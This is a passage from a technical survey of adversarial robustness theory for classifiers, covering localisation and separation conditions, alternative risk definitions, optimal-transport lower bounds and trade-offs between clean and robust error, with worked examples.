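Vol(A⁻) ≤ (1 − ε)^n Vol(A) ≤ exp(−nε) Vol(A)

For images with 3,072 coordinates and an l2 budget of 0.5, a ball that contains the whole cube and every perturbed image has a radius of about 28. Scaling the ball to radius 1 reduces the budget to 0.018, and A⁻ then has at most about 10⁻²⁴ of the volume of A. If the K classes are equally likely, most of each class must lie in a similarly small volume, but the share allowed outside it rises from δ to Kδ, or tenfold for ten classes.

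Localisation alone is far from sufficient for robustness. Uniform data on the cube easily meet the condition, because the cube fills only about 10⁻⁹⁹⁰ of that ball. Yet with ten equal classes, the attacker defeats every perfect classifier on at least 94 percent of inputs. Pal and colleagues point to a more obvious failure, in which all the classes lie in the same small volume, so they add a separation condition. Suppose each class k has a set S_k that contains at least 1 − δ of the class's inputs, and at most γ of the class's inputs lie within 2ε of the other classes' sets. Then some classifier has a robust error of at most δ + γ. It assigns label k to every point within ε of S_k, except where the neighbourhoods of two classes overlap.

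They also construct a problem on the unit sphere where the impossibility theorems do not rule out robustness. One class lies in a cap of radius 0.1 around a point Q, so concentrated near Q that an input's distance from Q is uniform between 0 and 0.1. The other class is uniform over the rest of the sphere, and the two classes are equally likely. If a classifier separates them with a flat cut along the cap's edge, a perturbation of size ε can cause an error on a first-class input only if the input lies within ε of the edge. For ε = 0.03, that is 30 percent of the first class. In high dimensions almost none of the second class is vulnerable, so the robust error is about 15 percent however large the dimension. The bound of Shafahi and colleagues is vacuous here because the density at Q is infinite.

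### Image classes at rising resolution

In June 2026, Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues tested whether photographs are localised and whether that makes them safer. They used three collections of images: 15 kinds of vegetable seed, 30 kinds of food, and the output of ten AI image generators, where the task is to name the generator. They shrank each high-resolution image to several sizes, which changed the number of coordinates but not the subject.

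To measure localisation, they fitted a box around each class, with its sides along the directions in which the class varies most and least, and computed λ from

volume of the box = exp(−λn)

The geometric mean of the side lengths is then exp(−λ). For the seeds, the average λ rose from 0.80 at 32 × 32 pixels to 2.91 at 96 × 96, so the mean side shrank from 0.45 to 0.05. Part of the rise comes from the method. A box around fewer images than dimensions has zero volume, so the study used flips, rotations, crops and compression to produce at least 30,000 images per class. That is only slightly more than the 27,648 dimensions at 96 × 96 pixels, so even independent normal data would look flattened in some directions. This effect would add about 0.4 to λ, but the remaining increase is still large.

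The theorem about bounded densities gives no useful bound when classes are this localised, because a class inside such a box has a density of at least exp(λn) somewhere. For λ = 0.8, the bound is informative in high dimensions only if the attacker may change each coordinate by about half of the full brightness range, which is enough to turn any image uniformly grey.

They trained 192 networks to attack, using four architectures, each with ordinary training, adversarial training and two kinds of input cleaning, at four resolutions on three image collections. For each network, they recorded the mean squared change per coordinate at which PGD could fool it on 90 percent of the images it had classified correctly. The table converts the figures for the most robust network at the lowest and highest resolutions.

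| Images | Average λ, 32 to 96 pixels wide | Change per coordinate in brightness levels, 64 to 400 pixels wide | l2 length of the change, 64 to 400 pixels wide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vegetable seeds | 0.80 to 2.91 | 6.6 to 1.7 | 2.9 to 4.6 |
| Food | 0.82 to 2.27 | 4.5 to 1.9 | 2.0 to 5.2 |
| AI-generated images | 1.28 to 2.70 | 2.2 to 0.45 | 0.9 to 1.2 |

The classes became more localised, yet the attacks needed less change per pixel, which Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues describe as attacks becoming easier. However, the total l2 length of the change increased by a factor of between 1.3 and 2.7. This increase for the photographs lies between those given by two simple models. For uniform data on the cube, the l2 budget in the theorem is the same in every dimension, so the factor would be 1. For images enlarged by repeating each pixel, Shafahi and colleagues prove that the l2 budget needed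 to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the width, so the factor would be 6.25.

Repeating pixels can make trained networks more fragile, even though the theorem rules out any loss in the robustness that the best classifier could reach. When Shafahi and colleagues enlarged the MNIST digits this way, networks with ordinary training became much easier to fool. With adversarial training, the perturbation budget needed to fool the networks doubled whenever the image width doubled, as the theorem predicts. In the 2026 study, the budget grew more slowly than this even for adversarially trained networks.

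A higher resolution cannot in itself make the best possible classifier less robust per pixel. Suppose each pixel of the small image is the average of a block of pixels in the large one. A classifier for large images can shrink its input first and then apply any classifier made for small images. Averaging never increases the root-mean-square change per coordinate, nor the largest change, so an attack on the large image becomes an attack of at most the same size on the small one. At any fixed budget per coordinate, the lowest robust error for large images is therefore no higher than for small ones. (The study shrank its images by bilinear interpolation, so its figures for small images would not carry over exactly.)

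The trend in the 2026 study therefore probably reflects what the networks learned at each resolution more than a limit set by the geometry of the data. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues leave open whether the cause is high-dimensional geometry, the distribution of real images or the networks' architecture. The averaging argument narrows these possibilities but does not explain why training on larger images fails to find classifiers at least as robust as those learned from smaller ones. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues also did not test whether the classes are separated, which they consider intractable for real image distributions. Their evidence of localisation therefore covers only one of the two conditions under which Pal and colleagues can guarantee a robust classifier.

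## When the true label also changes, and when the classes are separated by a gap

In the 3,072-dimensional cube with the sum rule, an attacker with a budget of eight brightness levels can change the perfect classifier's output on all but about 2 inputs in a billion. But the sum rule labels every point of the cube, including those the attacker produces. An input whose coordinates average 0.499 has label 0. If the attacker raises every coordinate by 0.002, the average becomes 0.501, and both the true label and the classifier's output change to 1. The classifier is right about the point it received, and several researchers have objected that robust error should not count this as a mistake.

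### Three ways to judge a perturbed input

Let c(x) be the true label of x, for every x in the input space, and let x′ be a point within the attacker's budget of x. Diochnos, Mahloujifar and Mahmoody (2018), in *Adversarial Risk and Robustness*, sort the definitions in use by what they compare the output h(x′) with:

corrupted instance: h(x′) ≠ c(x)

prediction change: h(x′) ≠ h(x)

error region: h(x′) ≠ c(x′)

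The risk under each definition is the probability that such an x′ exists. Corrupted-instance risk is the robust error used so far, and prediction-change risk is the boundary mass. Error-region risk is the probability that an input lies within the budget of a point that h mislabels.

If h equals c everywhere, the corrupted-instance and prediction-change conditions are the same, and the risk under either can be close to 1. The error-region condition can never hold, so the error-region risk is 0 at every budget.

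Under the error-region definition, the effect that Ding and colleagues describe disappears for maps that cover the whole new input space. After such a map T, the true label of a point u is c(T⁻¹(u)), which is also the transformed classifier's output, so the classifier's risk is 0 before and after the map. In the cube, robust error therefore rises from 2ε to nearly 1 only because the attacker can change the true label of a larger share of inputs.

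The zero is fragile, however. The table returns to the one-dimensional threshold example, with the true threshold at 1/2 and a budget of 0.1.

| Classifier's threshold | Clean error | Corrupted instance | Prediction change | Error region |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 20% | 20% | 0 |
| 0.501 | 0.1% | 20% | 20% | 20.1% |
| 0.65 | 15% | 25% | 20% | 35% |

The objection in this form helps only a perfect classifier. Moving the threshold from 0.5 to 0.501 mislabels the points in between, and every input from 0.4 to 0.601 can reach them. Similarly, in the cube, a classifier that misplaces the sum rule's threshold by a thousandth of a brightness level in the average has a clean error of only about 0.03 percent, but its error-region risk at eight levels rises from 0 to nearly 1.

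Diochnos and colleagues prove a general version for uniformly random strings of n bits, where the attacker's budget is the number of bits changed. For any classifier with a clean error of 1 percent, changing about 1.17√n bits is enough to move half of all strings into the error region, and changing about 2.34√n is enough for 99 percent. With 10,000 bits, that is 117 and 234 changes. If the clean error is only one in a million, about 238 changes are still enough for half of the strings.

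The standard definitions can also make a classifier look safer than it is. A monotone conjunction is a rule that outputs 1 when every bit on some list is 1. Suppose the true list has 10 bits and the learned list has those 10 plus 30 more. The learned rule is wrong on only about one random string in a thousand. Changing its output from 0 to 1 takes 20 bit changes on average, because all 40 listed bits must be 1. An attacker can reach the error region with only 5 changes on average, by setting the 10 bits on the true list to 1. The true label is then 1, but the learned rule still outputs 0 because some of the other 30 bits are almost certainly 0. Lists with extra bits are common in practice with Find-S, a classic algorithm that starts with every bit on the list and removes one only when a training example with label 1 has a 0 there.

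### Comparing with a base classifier

Suggala, Prasad and colleagues (2019), in *Revisiting Adversarial Risk*, change the definition in a different way. They judge a classifier f against a base classifier g, which for photographs would be human vision. A perturbation δ within the budget is adversarial for f at x if

f(x) = g(x), g(x + δ) = g(x), and f(x + δ) ≠ g(x)

The middle condition excludes perturbations that change the true label. The condition on f(x) excludes inputs that f misclassifies without any perturbation, since the clean error already counts them. The adversarial risk R_adv(f) is the probability that an adversarial perturbation exists. In the threshold example, this risk is 0 for the true threshold and 10 percent for a threshold of 0.65, because the attacker can fool the second classifier on inputs between 0.65 and 0.75.

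Their main theorem takes g to be a Bayes classifier. Every function f that minimises

R(f) + λ R_adv(f)

is then also a Bayes classifier, for any λ ≥ 0. The proof is short. The base classifier g has the lowest possible clean error, and its adversarial risk is 0, because no perturbation can both keep and change its output. Any f that is not a Bayes classifier has a higher clean error than g, and its adversarial risk cannot be below 0, so its total is higher. Accuracy and robustness therefore never conflict under this definition. With a further condition, that no label is close to a coin toss, the theorem also holds for the logistic loss, a smooth substitute for the 0-1 loss that training can minimise.

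Much of the theorem's conclusion follows from the definition, since g is robust by construction. The theorem also gives no guarantee for classifiers that are only nearly as accurate as g. Suggala and colleagues show this with two Gaussian classes whose means differ in only a few coordinates. Suppose that 10 of 3,072 coordinates carry information, every coordinate has standard deviation 1, and the two means lie on opposite sides of the origin, each at distance 3 from it. The Bayes error is 0.13 percent. Adding a weight of 1/√3062, or about 0.018, on each uninformative coordinate raises the clean error only to 0.22 percent. But an attacker who moves those 3,062 coordinates by 0.33 each, and leaves the informative ones alone, fools the classifier on more than 99 percent of inputs. These attacks don't change the Bayes classifier's output, so they all count under the new definition.

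Suggala and colleagues also conclude that ordinary training is enough when all Bayes classifiers agree outside a set of probability zero, provided that training finds a Bayes classifier. As before, this conclusion requires excluding isolated exceptions, because even under the new definition, the earlier threshold rule with its output reversed at five points has an adversarial risk of 90 percent at budget 0.1.

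### When the standard definition is the right one

The three definitions agree when the classifier is correct on the original inputs and no perturbation within the budget changes the true label. Diochnos and colleagues state both assumptions explicitly. Malekzadeh Goradel and colleagues consider them approximately true for accurate image classifiers and small perturbations, so the choice of definition makes little difference in that setting.

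Experimenters choose budgets small enough that the true label should not change. A change of eight brightness levels is usually hard to see, so a photograph of a cat should still have the label "cat". The standard definition then needs only the label that comes with the image. Measuring error-region risk would require a true label for every perturbed image that the attack tries.

The user may also want to know the label of the original. If an attacker tampers with a recording, the user usually wants to know what it contained before the tampering. A corrupted-instance error is then a real failure, even if another label would be correct for the altered recording.

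The assumption fails for larger budgets. Suggala and colleagues cite a user study suggesting that l-infinity changes of 0.1, or about 25 brightness levels, can change what people see in CIFAR-10 images. They consider the question open for the smaller budgets that experiments normally use.

They also show when the standard definition creates no conflict between clean accuracy and robustness. Their margin condition holds if some Bayes classifier has zero boundary mass at the given budget. Minimising clean error plus any multiple of the standard adversarial term then still gives a Bayes classifier. If the condition fails, a large enough multiple gives a classifier with clean error above the Bayes error.

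Suggala and colleagues tested this result with inputs distributed uniformly over two squares with sides of length 2, centred at (−2, 0) and (2, 0). Inputs have label 1 with probability 0.7 in the right-hand square and 0.3 in the left-hand square, so the Bayes error is 30 percent. A vertical boundary halfway between the squares is at distance 1 from both. They fitted linear classifiers to 100,000 samples. For budgets up to 1, the clean error stayed at 30 percent. For larger budgets, it rose above 30 percent when the adversarial term had a large weight, but not when the weight was small. Because the labels are noisy, the result depends on the empty space between the squares and does not require the input to determine the label.

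### Data that do not fill the space

The objection at the start of the section assumed that every point in the cube has a true label. Petersen and Zech use a ground-truth rule that can also give a third label, "nonrelevant", to inputs such as pure noise. The support of a distribution is the smallest closed set that holds all its probability. A distribution exhausts the domain if every point is either in its support or nonrelevant. They count a perturbation of x to x′ as an adversarial example only if the ground truth gives x and x′ the same relevant label, and the classifier labels x correctly but x′ incorrectly.

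If the distribution covers the whole domain, a Bayes classifier has no adversarial examples in this sense, because it agrees with the ground truth at every relevant point. This assumes that no label is random and that a Bayes classifier is correct at every point of the support. If the distribution leaves relevant points uncovered, a Bayes classifier may give them any label without affecting its clean error. A slightly altered photograph is such a point, because no camera would have produced it, but a person can still say what it shows.

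Suppose class 0 is uniform on [0.30, 0.33], class 1 is uniform on [0.67, 0.70], and the two are equally likely. No input falls between 0.33 and 0.67, so the three rules below all have a clean error of 0. The budget is 8/255, or about 0.031.

| Labels given to points in the gap | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Boundary mid-gap, at 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Boundary against class 0, at 0.33 | 0 | 50% |
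| 1 up to 0.5, then 0 up to 0.67 | 0 | 100% |

With the boundary at 0.33, the attacker can push every class 0 input across it. If 99 percent of inputs belonged to class 0, the robust error of that rule would be 99 percent. The rule in the bottom row places a boundary right next to each class, so its robust error is 100 percent.

For such data, the robust error of the Bayes classifier has no definite value. Excluding isolated exceptions doesn't help, because the gap contains an interval of unlabelled points and the distribution doesn't determine how to label them. Assuming that learning always arrives at a Bayes classifier, as Ding and colleagues do, doesn't help either. A map that jumps at the boundary creates the same ambiguity, because no input maps to the points in the gap it opens.

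In more dimensions, a boundary can pass through the middle of the gap and still lie close to every input. Petersen and Zech give an example with data on a line, which also works with a gap. Let the inputs be points (s, 0) in the plane, with s uniform on [−1, −0.1] and [0.1, 1], and let the true label of any point in the plane be the sign of its first coordinate. A vertical boundary through the origin is at least 0.1 from every input, so its robust error at 8/255 is 0. Now consider the classifier that outputs the sign of

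0.03 x_1 + x_2

It labels every input correctly, and its boundary crosses the line of data at the same point. But the boundary is nearly parallel to that line and passes within 0.03 of every input, so the robust error is 100 percent. An attacker can move (0.5, 0) to (0.5, −0.016), where the classifier outputs the wrong sign. The first coordinate is still 0.5, so the true label has not changed, and the attack succeeds under all three definitions.

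Ordinary training can produce such boundaries. Suggala and colleagues analyse two Gaussian classes that vary in only k of d coordinates and are constant at 0 in the rest. The constant coordinates never affect the loss, so gradient descent leaves their weights at the random values they started with. With high probability, the resulting linear classifier has the lowest possible clean error and an adversarial risk of at least 95 percent, at an l-infinity budget that shrinks in proportion to 1/√(d − k). (Their theorem gives the clean error as exactly 0, but it should be the excess over the Bayes error, because the two Gaussian classes overlap.)

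### A robust classifier built from distances

When the classes are far enough apart, a classifier exists that makes no errors, even under attack. Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) prove this by construction in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*. Let D_j(x) be the distance, in the attacker's norm, from x to the nearest point in the support of class j. The classifier outputs the class with the smallest D_j(x).

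Suppose that the supports of any two classes lie more than 2ε apart. Take an input x from class y and a perturbation δ of size at most ε. Since x itself belongs to class y,

D_y(x + δ) ≤ ε

Every point of another class j is more than 2ε from x, and the perturbation can bring it closer by at most ε, so

D_j(x + δ) > 2ε − ε = ε

Class y is therefore still the nearest, and the output does not change. The clean error and the robust error are both 0, in any norm and any number of dimensions. (The published theorem allows the classes to be exactly 2ε apart. The attacker could then reach a point halfway between them, where the distances tie, so the inequality has to be strict.)

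Separation is also necessary for zero robust error, apart from the borderline case. If the supports of two classes contain points a and b less than 2ε apart, the attacker can move all inputs sufficiently close to either point to the midpoint. Any label the classifier gives the midpoint is wrong for at least one of these two groups of inputs. Both groups have positive probability, so the lowest robust error is above 0, though it may be tiny. Pal and colleagues' condition for a robust classifier is a looser version of separation that allows a small share of inputs to be this close.

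Yang and colleagues also express the result through the steepness of a score. With two classes at least 2r apart, let

f(x) = ( D_0(x) − D_1(x) ) / 2r

and output 1 when f is positive. On every input f is at least 1 in size, and a perturbation of size t changes it by at most t/r. The sign therefore cannot change for t below r. A robust classifier thus needs no sudden changes near the data, because its score can fall gradually across the gap.

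Neural networks can represent functions of this kind. Petersen and Zech prove that for any m training points with two labels, some network labels every point correctly and has no adversarial example within half the smallest distance between points with opposite labels. The network's depth grows like log m and its width like dm, where d is the input dimension. For the 50,000 training images of CIFAR-10, dm is about 154 million units per layer. The theorem does not cover inputs outside the training set or show that training would find the network.

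### How far apart the images are

To see whether classes of real images are separated, Yang and colleagues measured l-infinity distances in four datasets: MNIST (digits), CIFAR-10, SVHN (house numbers), and Restricted ImageNet, which contains photographs from some of ImageNet's classes. For each training image, they found the nearest training image with a different label. They did the same for each test image, again searching the training set. The table gives the smallest distance of each kind for each dataset.

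| Images | Usual budget | Twice the budget | Smallest distance, training to training | Smallest distance, test to training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.737 | 0.812 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.212 | 0.220 |
| SVHN | 0.031 | 0.062 | 0.094 | 0.110 |
| Restricted ImageNet | 0.005 | 0.01 | 0.180 | 0.224 |

All eight distances exceed twice the budget, and MNIST's would do so even at the budget of 0.3 that Ding and colleagues used. The distances leave out a few images. SVHN contains one image that appears twice with different labels and another that is almost pure noise, and Yang and colleagues removed three of its 73,257 training examples to obtain the distance of 0.094. Restricted ImageNet has three pairs of duplicates and two very noisy images.

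An l-infinity distance of 0.212 means only that any two CIFAR-10 images with different labels differ by at least 54 brightness levels in at least one colour value of one pixel. The other 3,071 values could be identical.

The distances also come from finite samples, whereas the theorem is about the supports of the classes. Yang and colleagues acknowledge this, but argue that even if the supports come close together, close pairs are too rare to show up in the test sets, so they still expect high accuracy and robustness to be possible on those sets.

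The absence of close pairs in a sample does little to prove that the classes are separated by a gap, as the unit cube shows. Suppose we draw 50,000 points uniformly from the cube with 3,072 dimensions and label them by the sum rule. Any two points almost certainly differ by a large amount in some coordinate, and the closest pair with different labels will typically be about 0.92 apart. By this measure the sample is better separated than any of the four image collections. Yet the two classes touch, and nearly every input has points of the other class within eight brightness levels. The sample contains no such close pairs because 50,000 points are far too few.

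Human vision gives better evidence that photographs are separated at these budgets. If people give a photograph and all its perturbed copies the same label, and the labels in the collection come from people, then human labelling is an accurate and robust classifier. Suggala and colleagues start from this observation, which makes it plausible that a robust classifier for photographs exists. However, the networks that Yang and colleagues trained on CIFAR-10 still had robust errors of at least 47 percent.

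### Labelling the gap by the nearest input

Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Consistent Non-Parametric Methods for Maximizing Robustness*, propose a rule for choosing among Bayes classifiers. Their neighbourhood optimal classifier agrees with the Bayes classifier on the support of the data and, everywhere else, outputs the Bayes classifier's label for the nearest point of the support. If the input determines the label and the classes are separated, it is the same as Yang and colleagues' distance rule.

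The rule does not require a budget. Suppose inputs in [0, 0.1] and [0.8, 0.9] have label 1, and inputs in [0.14, 0.24] have label 0. The neighbourhood optimal classifier places its boundaries at 0.12 and 0.52. Its prediction then stays the same under any shift smaller than 0.02 for inputs in [0, 0.1], and under any shift smaller than 0.28 for inputs in [0.8, 0.9]. No single budget suits both gaps. At a budget of 0.1, no classifier can protect all the inputs near the narrow gap. At 0.01, a boundary at 0.78 is as good as one at 0.52, although it leaves inputs at 0.8 with a margin of only 0.02.

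Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri therefore replace the fixed ball around each input x with a region V_x, the set of points closer to x than to any input with the other label. If the attacker may move x only within V_x, the robust error of the neighbourhood optimal classifier equals the Bayes error. They also show that no classifier can achieve this if every region is enlarged. Another classifier can still do better around some inputs if it does worse around others, so they call theirs a local maximum.

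At a fixed budget that trade can be worthwhile. Let class 0 be uniform on [0, 0.45] and class 1 uniform on [0.5, 0.55], each with probability 1/2, and let the budget be 0.04. The gap of 0.05 is too narrow for any classifier to have a robust error of 0. The neighbourhood optimal classifier has its boundary at 0.475 and a robust error of 16.7 percent, with 1.7 points from class 0 and 15 from class 1. Moving the boundary to 0.46 reduces the robust error to 3.3 percent, all from class 0. The clean error is 0 in both cases. The neighbourhood optimal boundary depends only on the positions of the classes, not on their densities near the gap.

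Some simple learning methods approach the neighbourhood optimal classifier as the number of examples n grows. A nearest-neighbour classifier with k votes reaches the Bayes error if k grows without limit while k/n shrinks to zero. Bhattacharjee and Chaudhuri show that it also approaches the neighbourhood optimal classifier if, in addition, k grows faster than log n. Slower growth can fail even in one dimension, such as when x is uniform on [0,1] and has label 1 with probability x. With so few votes, the majority is wrong by chance in a few small regions. These regions hold too little probability to affect the clean error noticeably, but an attacker can move nearby inputs into them.

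## Whether another classifier has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier

When two classes touch or overlap, no classifier has a robust error of zero. But a classifier that makes more mistakes than the Bayes classifier on clean inputs may make fewer under attack.

### Erasing an island

Let x be uniform on [0,1]. The label is 1 on a short interval of width h, well away from both ends, and 0 everywhere else. The Bayes classifier outputs 1 exactly on this island, so its clean error is 0. An attacker with budget ε can push an input off the island if it lies within ε of an edge, which has probability min(h, 2ε). The attacker can also push inputs onto the island from up to ε away on either side, which has probability 2ε. A classifier that ignores the island and always outputs 0 is wrong on the island and nowhere else, with or without an attack. The two robust errors are therefore

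keeping the island: min(h, 2ε) + 2ε

erasing the island: h

Erasing gives a lower robust error than the Bayes classifier whenever h is below 4ε. With h = 0.01 and ε = 0.03, it lowers the robust error from 7 percent to 1 percent and raises the clean error from 0 to 1 percent.

For a wider island there is a better compromise. The table takes h = 0.1 and the same budget.

| What the classifier does with the island | Clean error | Robust error |
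|---|---|---|
| Keeps it | 0 | 12% |
| Shrinks it by 0.03 on each side | 6% | 10% |
| Erases it | 10% | 10% |

Shrinking the island prevents the attacker from moving outside inputs into it. The remaining interval is only 0.04 wide, so a shift of 0.03 can move any input out of it, and the attacker can still cause an error on every input in the original island. But when nobody attacks, the classifier labels the middle of the island correctly, and it does so without increasing robust error.

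### When a best robust classifier exists

Awasthi and colleagues use "adversarial Bayes risk" for the lowest possible robust error, which an adversarial Bayes classifier reaches. The phrase "adversarial Bayes error" is ambiguous because it could also mean the robust error of the ordinary Bayes classifier, which Ding and colleagues bound. For the narrow island, the adversarial Bayes risk is 1 percent and the ordinary Bayes classifier's robust error is 7 percent.

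Awasthi and colleagues prove that some classifier reaches the lowest possible robust error for attacks in any norm, provided at least one of the two classes has a density. This needs proof because a sequence of ever better classifiers might have no limit that is itself a classifier. Their 2021 version lacked the density condition and covered fewer norms, and they have since corrected it.

They also show that some adversarial Bayes classifier has no thin regions of output 1, in the sense that every point with that output lies in a ball of radius ε that has output 1 throughout. Changing any classifier's output to 0 at each point that lies in no such ball cannot raise its robust error. An input with label 1 is classified correctly under every attack only if the whole ball around it has output 1, and the change leaves all of those balls intact. For inputs with label 0, changing outputs to 0 cannot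 add errors. The change also removes any isolated region of output 1 narrower than 2ε.

### Why it matters whether the best classifier is unique

The one-dimensional threshold example has many adversarial Bayes classifiers. At a budget of 0.1, every threshold from 0.4 to 0.6 has a robust error of 20 percent, although the clean error ranges from 0 at 0.5 to 10 percent at 0.4 and 0.6.

Frank distinguishes such cases from harmless ambiguity. Two adversarial Bayes classifiers are equivalent up to degeneracy if no relabeling of the points where they disagree raises the robust error. The classifiers that shrink and erase the island of width 0.1 are equivalent in this sense. Those with thresholds at 0.4 and 0.6 are not, because mixing both labels among the points between the thresholds would give the attacker more boundaries to use.

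The distinction affects training. Robust error jumps as a network's parameters change, so adversarial training minimises a smoother loss instead, usually a convex one such as the logistic loss. According to a theorem in *Adversarial Surrogate Risk Bounds for Binary Classification* (Frank, 2025), when the inputs have a density, driving the convex loss under attack to its minimum is guaranteed to drive the robust error to its minimum exactly when the adversarial Bayes classifier is unique up to degeneracy. The threshold example fails this condition at every positive budget.

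Suppose, as an extreme case, that both classes are uniform on the same ball of radius ε, so every label is a coin toss. A network gives every point the score 1/n, except the centre, which gets −1/n, and outputs the sign of the score. As n grows, the loss approaches its minimum. But an adversary can move any input to the centre or to a point with the opposite output, whichever is wrong, so the robust error is 100 percent for every n, while a constant classifier has 50 percent. The theorem implies that a low loss doesn't rule out such a classifier, but not that real training produces one. Some non-convex losses avoid this problem for every distribution.

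Frank also shows that in one dimension, if the Bayes error is zero and the inputs have a continuous, positive density on an interval, some adversarial Bayes classifier has all its boundary points within ε of the Bayes boundary. But some Bayes boundary points may have no robust boundary near them, because a robust classifier can erase an island (an interval of one class surrounded by the other), which removes the boundary points at both ends.

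### Pairing inputs from opposite classes

A pairing argument can show that no classifier does better, which comparing a few classifiers cannot. If an input with label 0 and an input with label 1 are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can, as before, move both to their midpoint, where any output is wrong for one of them. If class 0 inputs with total probability M can be paired in this way with class 1 inputs of equal total probability, every classifier has a robust error of at least M.

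The best pairing gives the exact answer:

lowest robust error = largest probability M that can be paired within 2ε

For two equally likely classes, this equals ½(1 − D), where D is the smallest fraction of either class that must be left unpaired. D is also the optimal transport cost between the classes, meaning the lowest total cost of moving one class's distribution onto the other's, when moves of up to 2ε cost 0 and longer moves cost 1 per unit of probability. Pydi and Jog (2019), in *Adversarial risk via optimal transport and optimal couplings*, derive the lowest robust error from such a cost and credit Bhagoji, Cullina and Mittal with a similar earlier result. García Trillos and García Trillos (2025), in *Lower Bounds on Adversarial Robustness for Multiclass Classification with General Loss Functions*, give a formula for any number of classes, which includes two classes of unequal size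 as a special case.

The bound is exact for a reason that resembles a classical fact about matchings in graphs. For any classifier, the inputs that an attack can make it misclassify include at least one member of every pair of inputs from different classes within 2ε of each other. Conversely, any set that includes a member of every such pair yields a classifier that an attack cannot make misclassify any input outside the set. This classifier gives all points within ε of each remaining input that input's label. The smallest such set has the same probability as the largest pairing.

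In the threshold example at budget 0.1, each input between 0.3 and 0.5 pairs with the one 0.2 above it. This pairs 20 percent of the probability, so no classifier has lower robust error than the Bayes classifier. For the island of width 0.01, every input on the island pairs with one outside, so the minimum robust error is 1 percent and erasing the island is optimal. For separated classes, no inputs pair and the minimum is zero.

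Pydi and Jog apply the formula to the training images of CIFAR-10, SVHN, MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, and obtain lower limits on robust error that are above zero. These limits depend heavily on the budget. Yang and colleagues found that CIFAR-10 training images with different labels are at least 0.212 apart in l-infinity distance. The limit on those images is therefore zero for every l-infinity budget below 0.106, which is more than three times the usual budget.

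### The diagonal boundary again

For the sum rule in the 3,072-dimensional cube, the Bayes classifier's robust error at 8/255 is almost 1, while a constant classifier's is 1/2. The pairing formula explains why no classifier has a robust error much below 1/2.

The argument is exact for Gaussian inputs whose label is the sign of the coordinate sum S. Subtracting 2S/d from every coordinate reflects an input across the boundary, which flips its label and leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged. Each input and its reflection are 2|S|/d apart in l-infinity distance, twice the distance from either to the boundary. The inputs within 2ε of their reflections are therefore exactly those that the attacker can push across the boundary, and they make up 91.8 percent of inputs at ε = 8/255. Every classifier has robust error of at least half that, 45.9 percent, and a constant classifier has 50 percent,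 so the minimum robust error is between 45.9 and 50 percent.

For the uniform cube, the same idea is only a heuristic. The average of the coordinates typically lies about 1.3 brightness levels from 1/2, so shifting every coordinate by two or three levels moves most inputs to an equally likely position on the other side. The pairing allows shifts of up to 16 levels. But about 1 percent of the coordinates lie so close to a face of the cube that the shift moves them outside it, and correcting them disturbs the pairing.

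A more rigorous version of the argument converts each uniform coordinate to a normal one, reflects the resulting point, and converts the coordinates back. This keeps the distribution on the cube uniform and moves almost every input by less than the permitted distance. By a normal approximation, it changes the label of only about 86 percent of inputs, but that still means every classifier has a robust error of at least about 43 percent.

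The effect that Ding and colleagues describe therefore still occurs when the learner may choose any classifier. For the boundary x_1 = 1/2, inputs within 2ε of the boundary pair with inputs on the other side, and the lowest robust error is 6.3 percent. The map that keeps the cube uniform and tilts the boundary raises this minimum to between 43 and 50 percent. The Bayes classifier can fail almost everywhere without every classifier doing so, because a constant classifier has a robust error of one half when the two classes are equally likely.

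### Where accuracy and robustness conflict

In the cube, the alternative to the Bayes classifier is useless on clean inputs. Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, construct a problem in which the alternative is good. The labels are −1 and 1, equally likely. The input has one strong feature x_1, which equals the label with probability p and its negative otherwise, and d weak features, which are independent normals with mean ηy and standard deviation 1. Each weak feature says little about the label y, but together they can determine it almost perfectly. With an l-infinity budget of at least 2η, every classifier satisfies

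robust accuracy ≤ p/(1 − p) × clean error

where robust accuracy is one minus the robust error.

The proof uses a single attack, which subtracts 2ηy from every weak feature. An attacked input with label 1 then has weak features with mean −η, just like a clean input with label −1. The two distributions differ only in the strong feature, which is 1 with probability p for the attacked input and 1 − p for the clean one. For p of 1/2 or more, the probabilities they assign to any given input therefore differ by a factor of at most p/(1 − p). If the classifier labels an attacked input correctly, it mislabels the identical clean input with the opposite label. Its accuracy under attack is therefore at most p/(1 − p) times its clean error.

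When p = 0.95, the factor p/(1 − p) is 19, so any classifier with a clean error of 1 percent has a robust error of at least 81 percent. With 3,072 weak features and η = 0.054, the Bayes classifier has a clean error of about 0.05 percent and, at a budget of 0.108, a robust error of about 99.4 percent. A classifier that uses only the strong feature has a clean error and a robust error of 5 percent.

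This conflict requires some label noise in the strong feature. If p were 1, the strong feature alone would give a perfect and robust classifier, and the bound would be vacuous.

Unequal class sizes can also create a conflict. Dobriban, Hassani and colleagues (2020), in *Provable tradeoffs in adversarially robust classification*, derive optimal robust classifiers for Gaussian classes and find that the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy grows with the imbalance. One dimension shows the mechanism. Let the classes have standard deviation 1 and means −m and m, and let label 1, the class at m, have probability π. An attacker with a budget below m effectively moves each mean towards the other by ε, so the best threshold is

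t = ln( (1 − π)/π ) / ( 2(m − ε) )

and setting ε = 0 gives the Bayes classifier. For equally likely classes t is 0 at every such budget, so the Bayes classifier is also the most robust. Frank finds the same for this case, and shows that once ε exceeds m the best robust classifiers are the constant ones.

With m = 2, a budget of 1 and 10 percent of inputs in class 1, the best threshold is 0.55 for clean error and 1.10 for robust error. Raising the threshold from 0.55 to 1.10 lowers the robust error from 8.7 to 7.0 percent and increases the clean error from 1.2 to 1.9 percent. The higher threshold misclassifies more inputs from the rare class and fewer from the common class.

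A difference in spread matters far more than one would expect from these numbers. In the earlier example of two Gaussian classes centred at 0, with standard deviations of 0.001 and 1, the Bayes classifier assigns inputs between −0.0037 and 0.0037 to the narrow class. Frank's formula for the optimal robust interval when the means are equal gives −0.035 to 0.035 at a budget of 8/255. With this wider interval, the attacker can push almost no inputs of the narrow class across the boundary.

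| Classifier, at budget 8/255 | Clean error | Robust error |
|---|---|---|
| Bayes classifier | 0.16% | 51.4% |
| Adversarial Bayes classifier | 1.4% | 2.7% |

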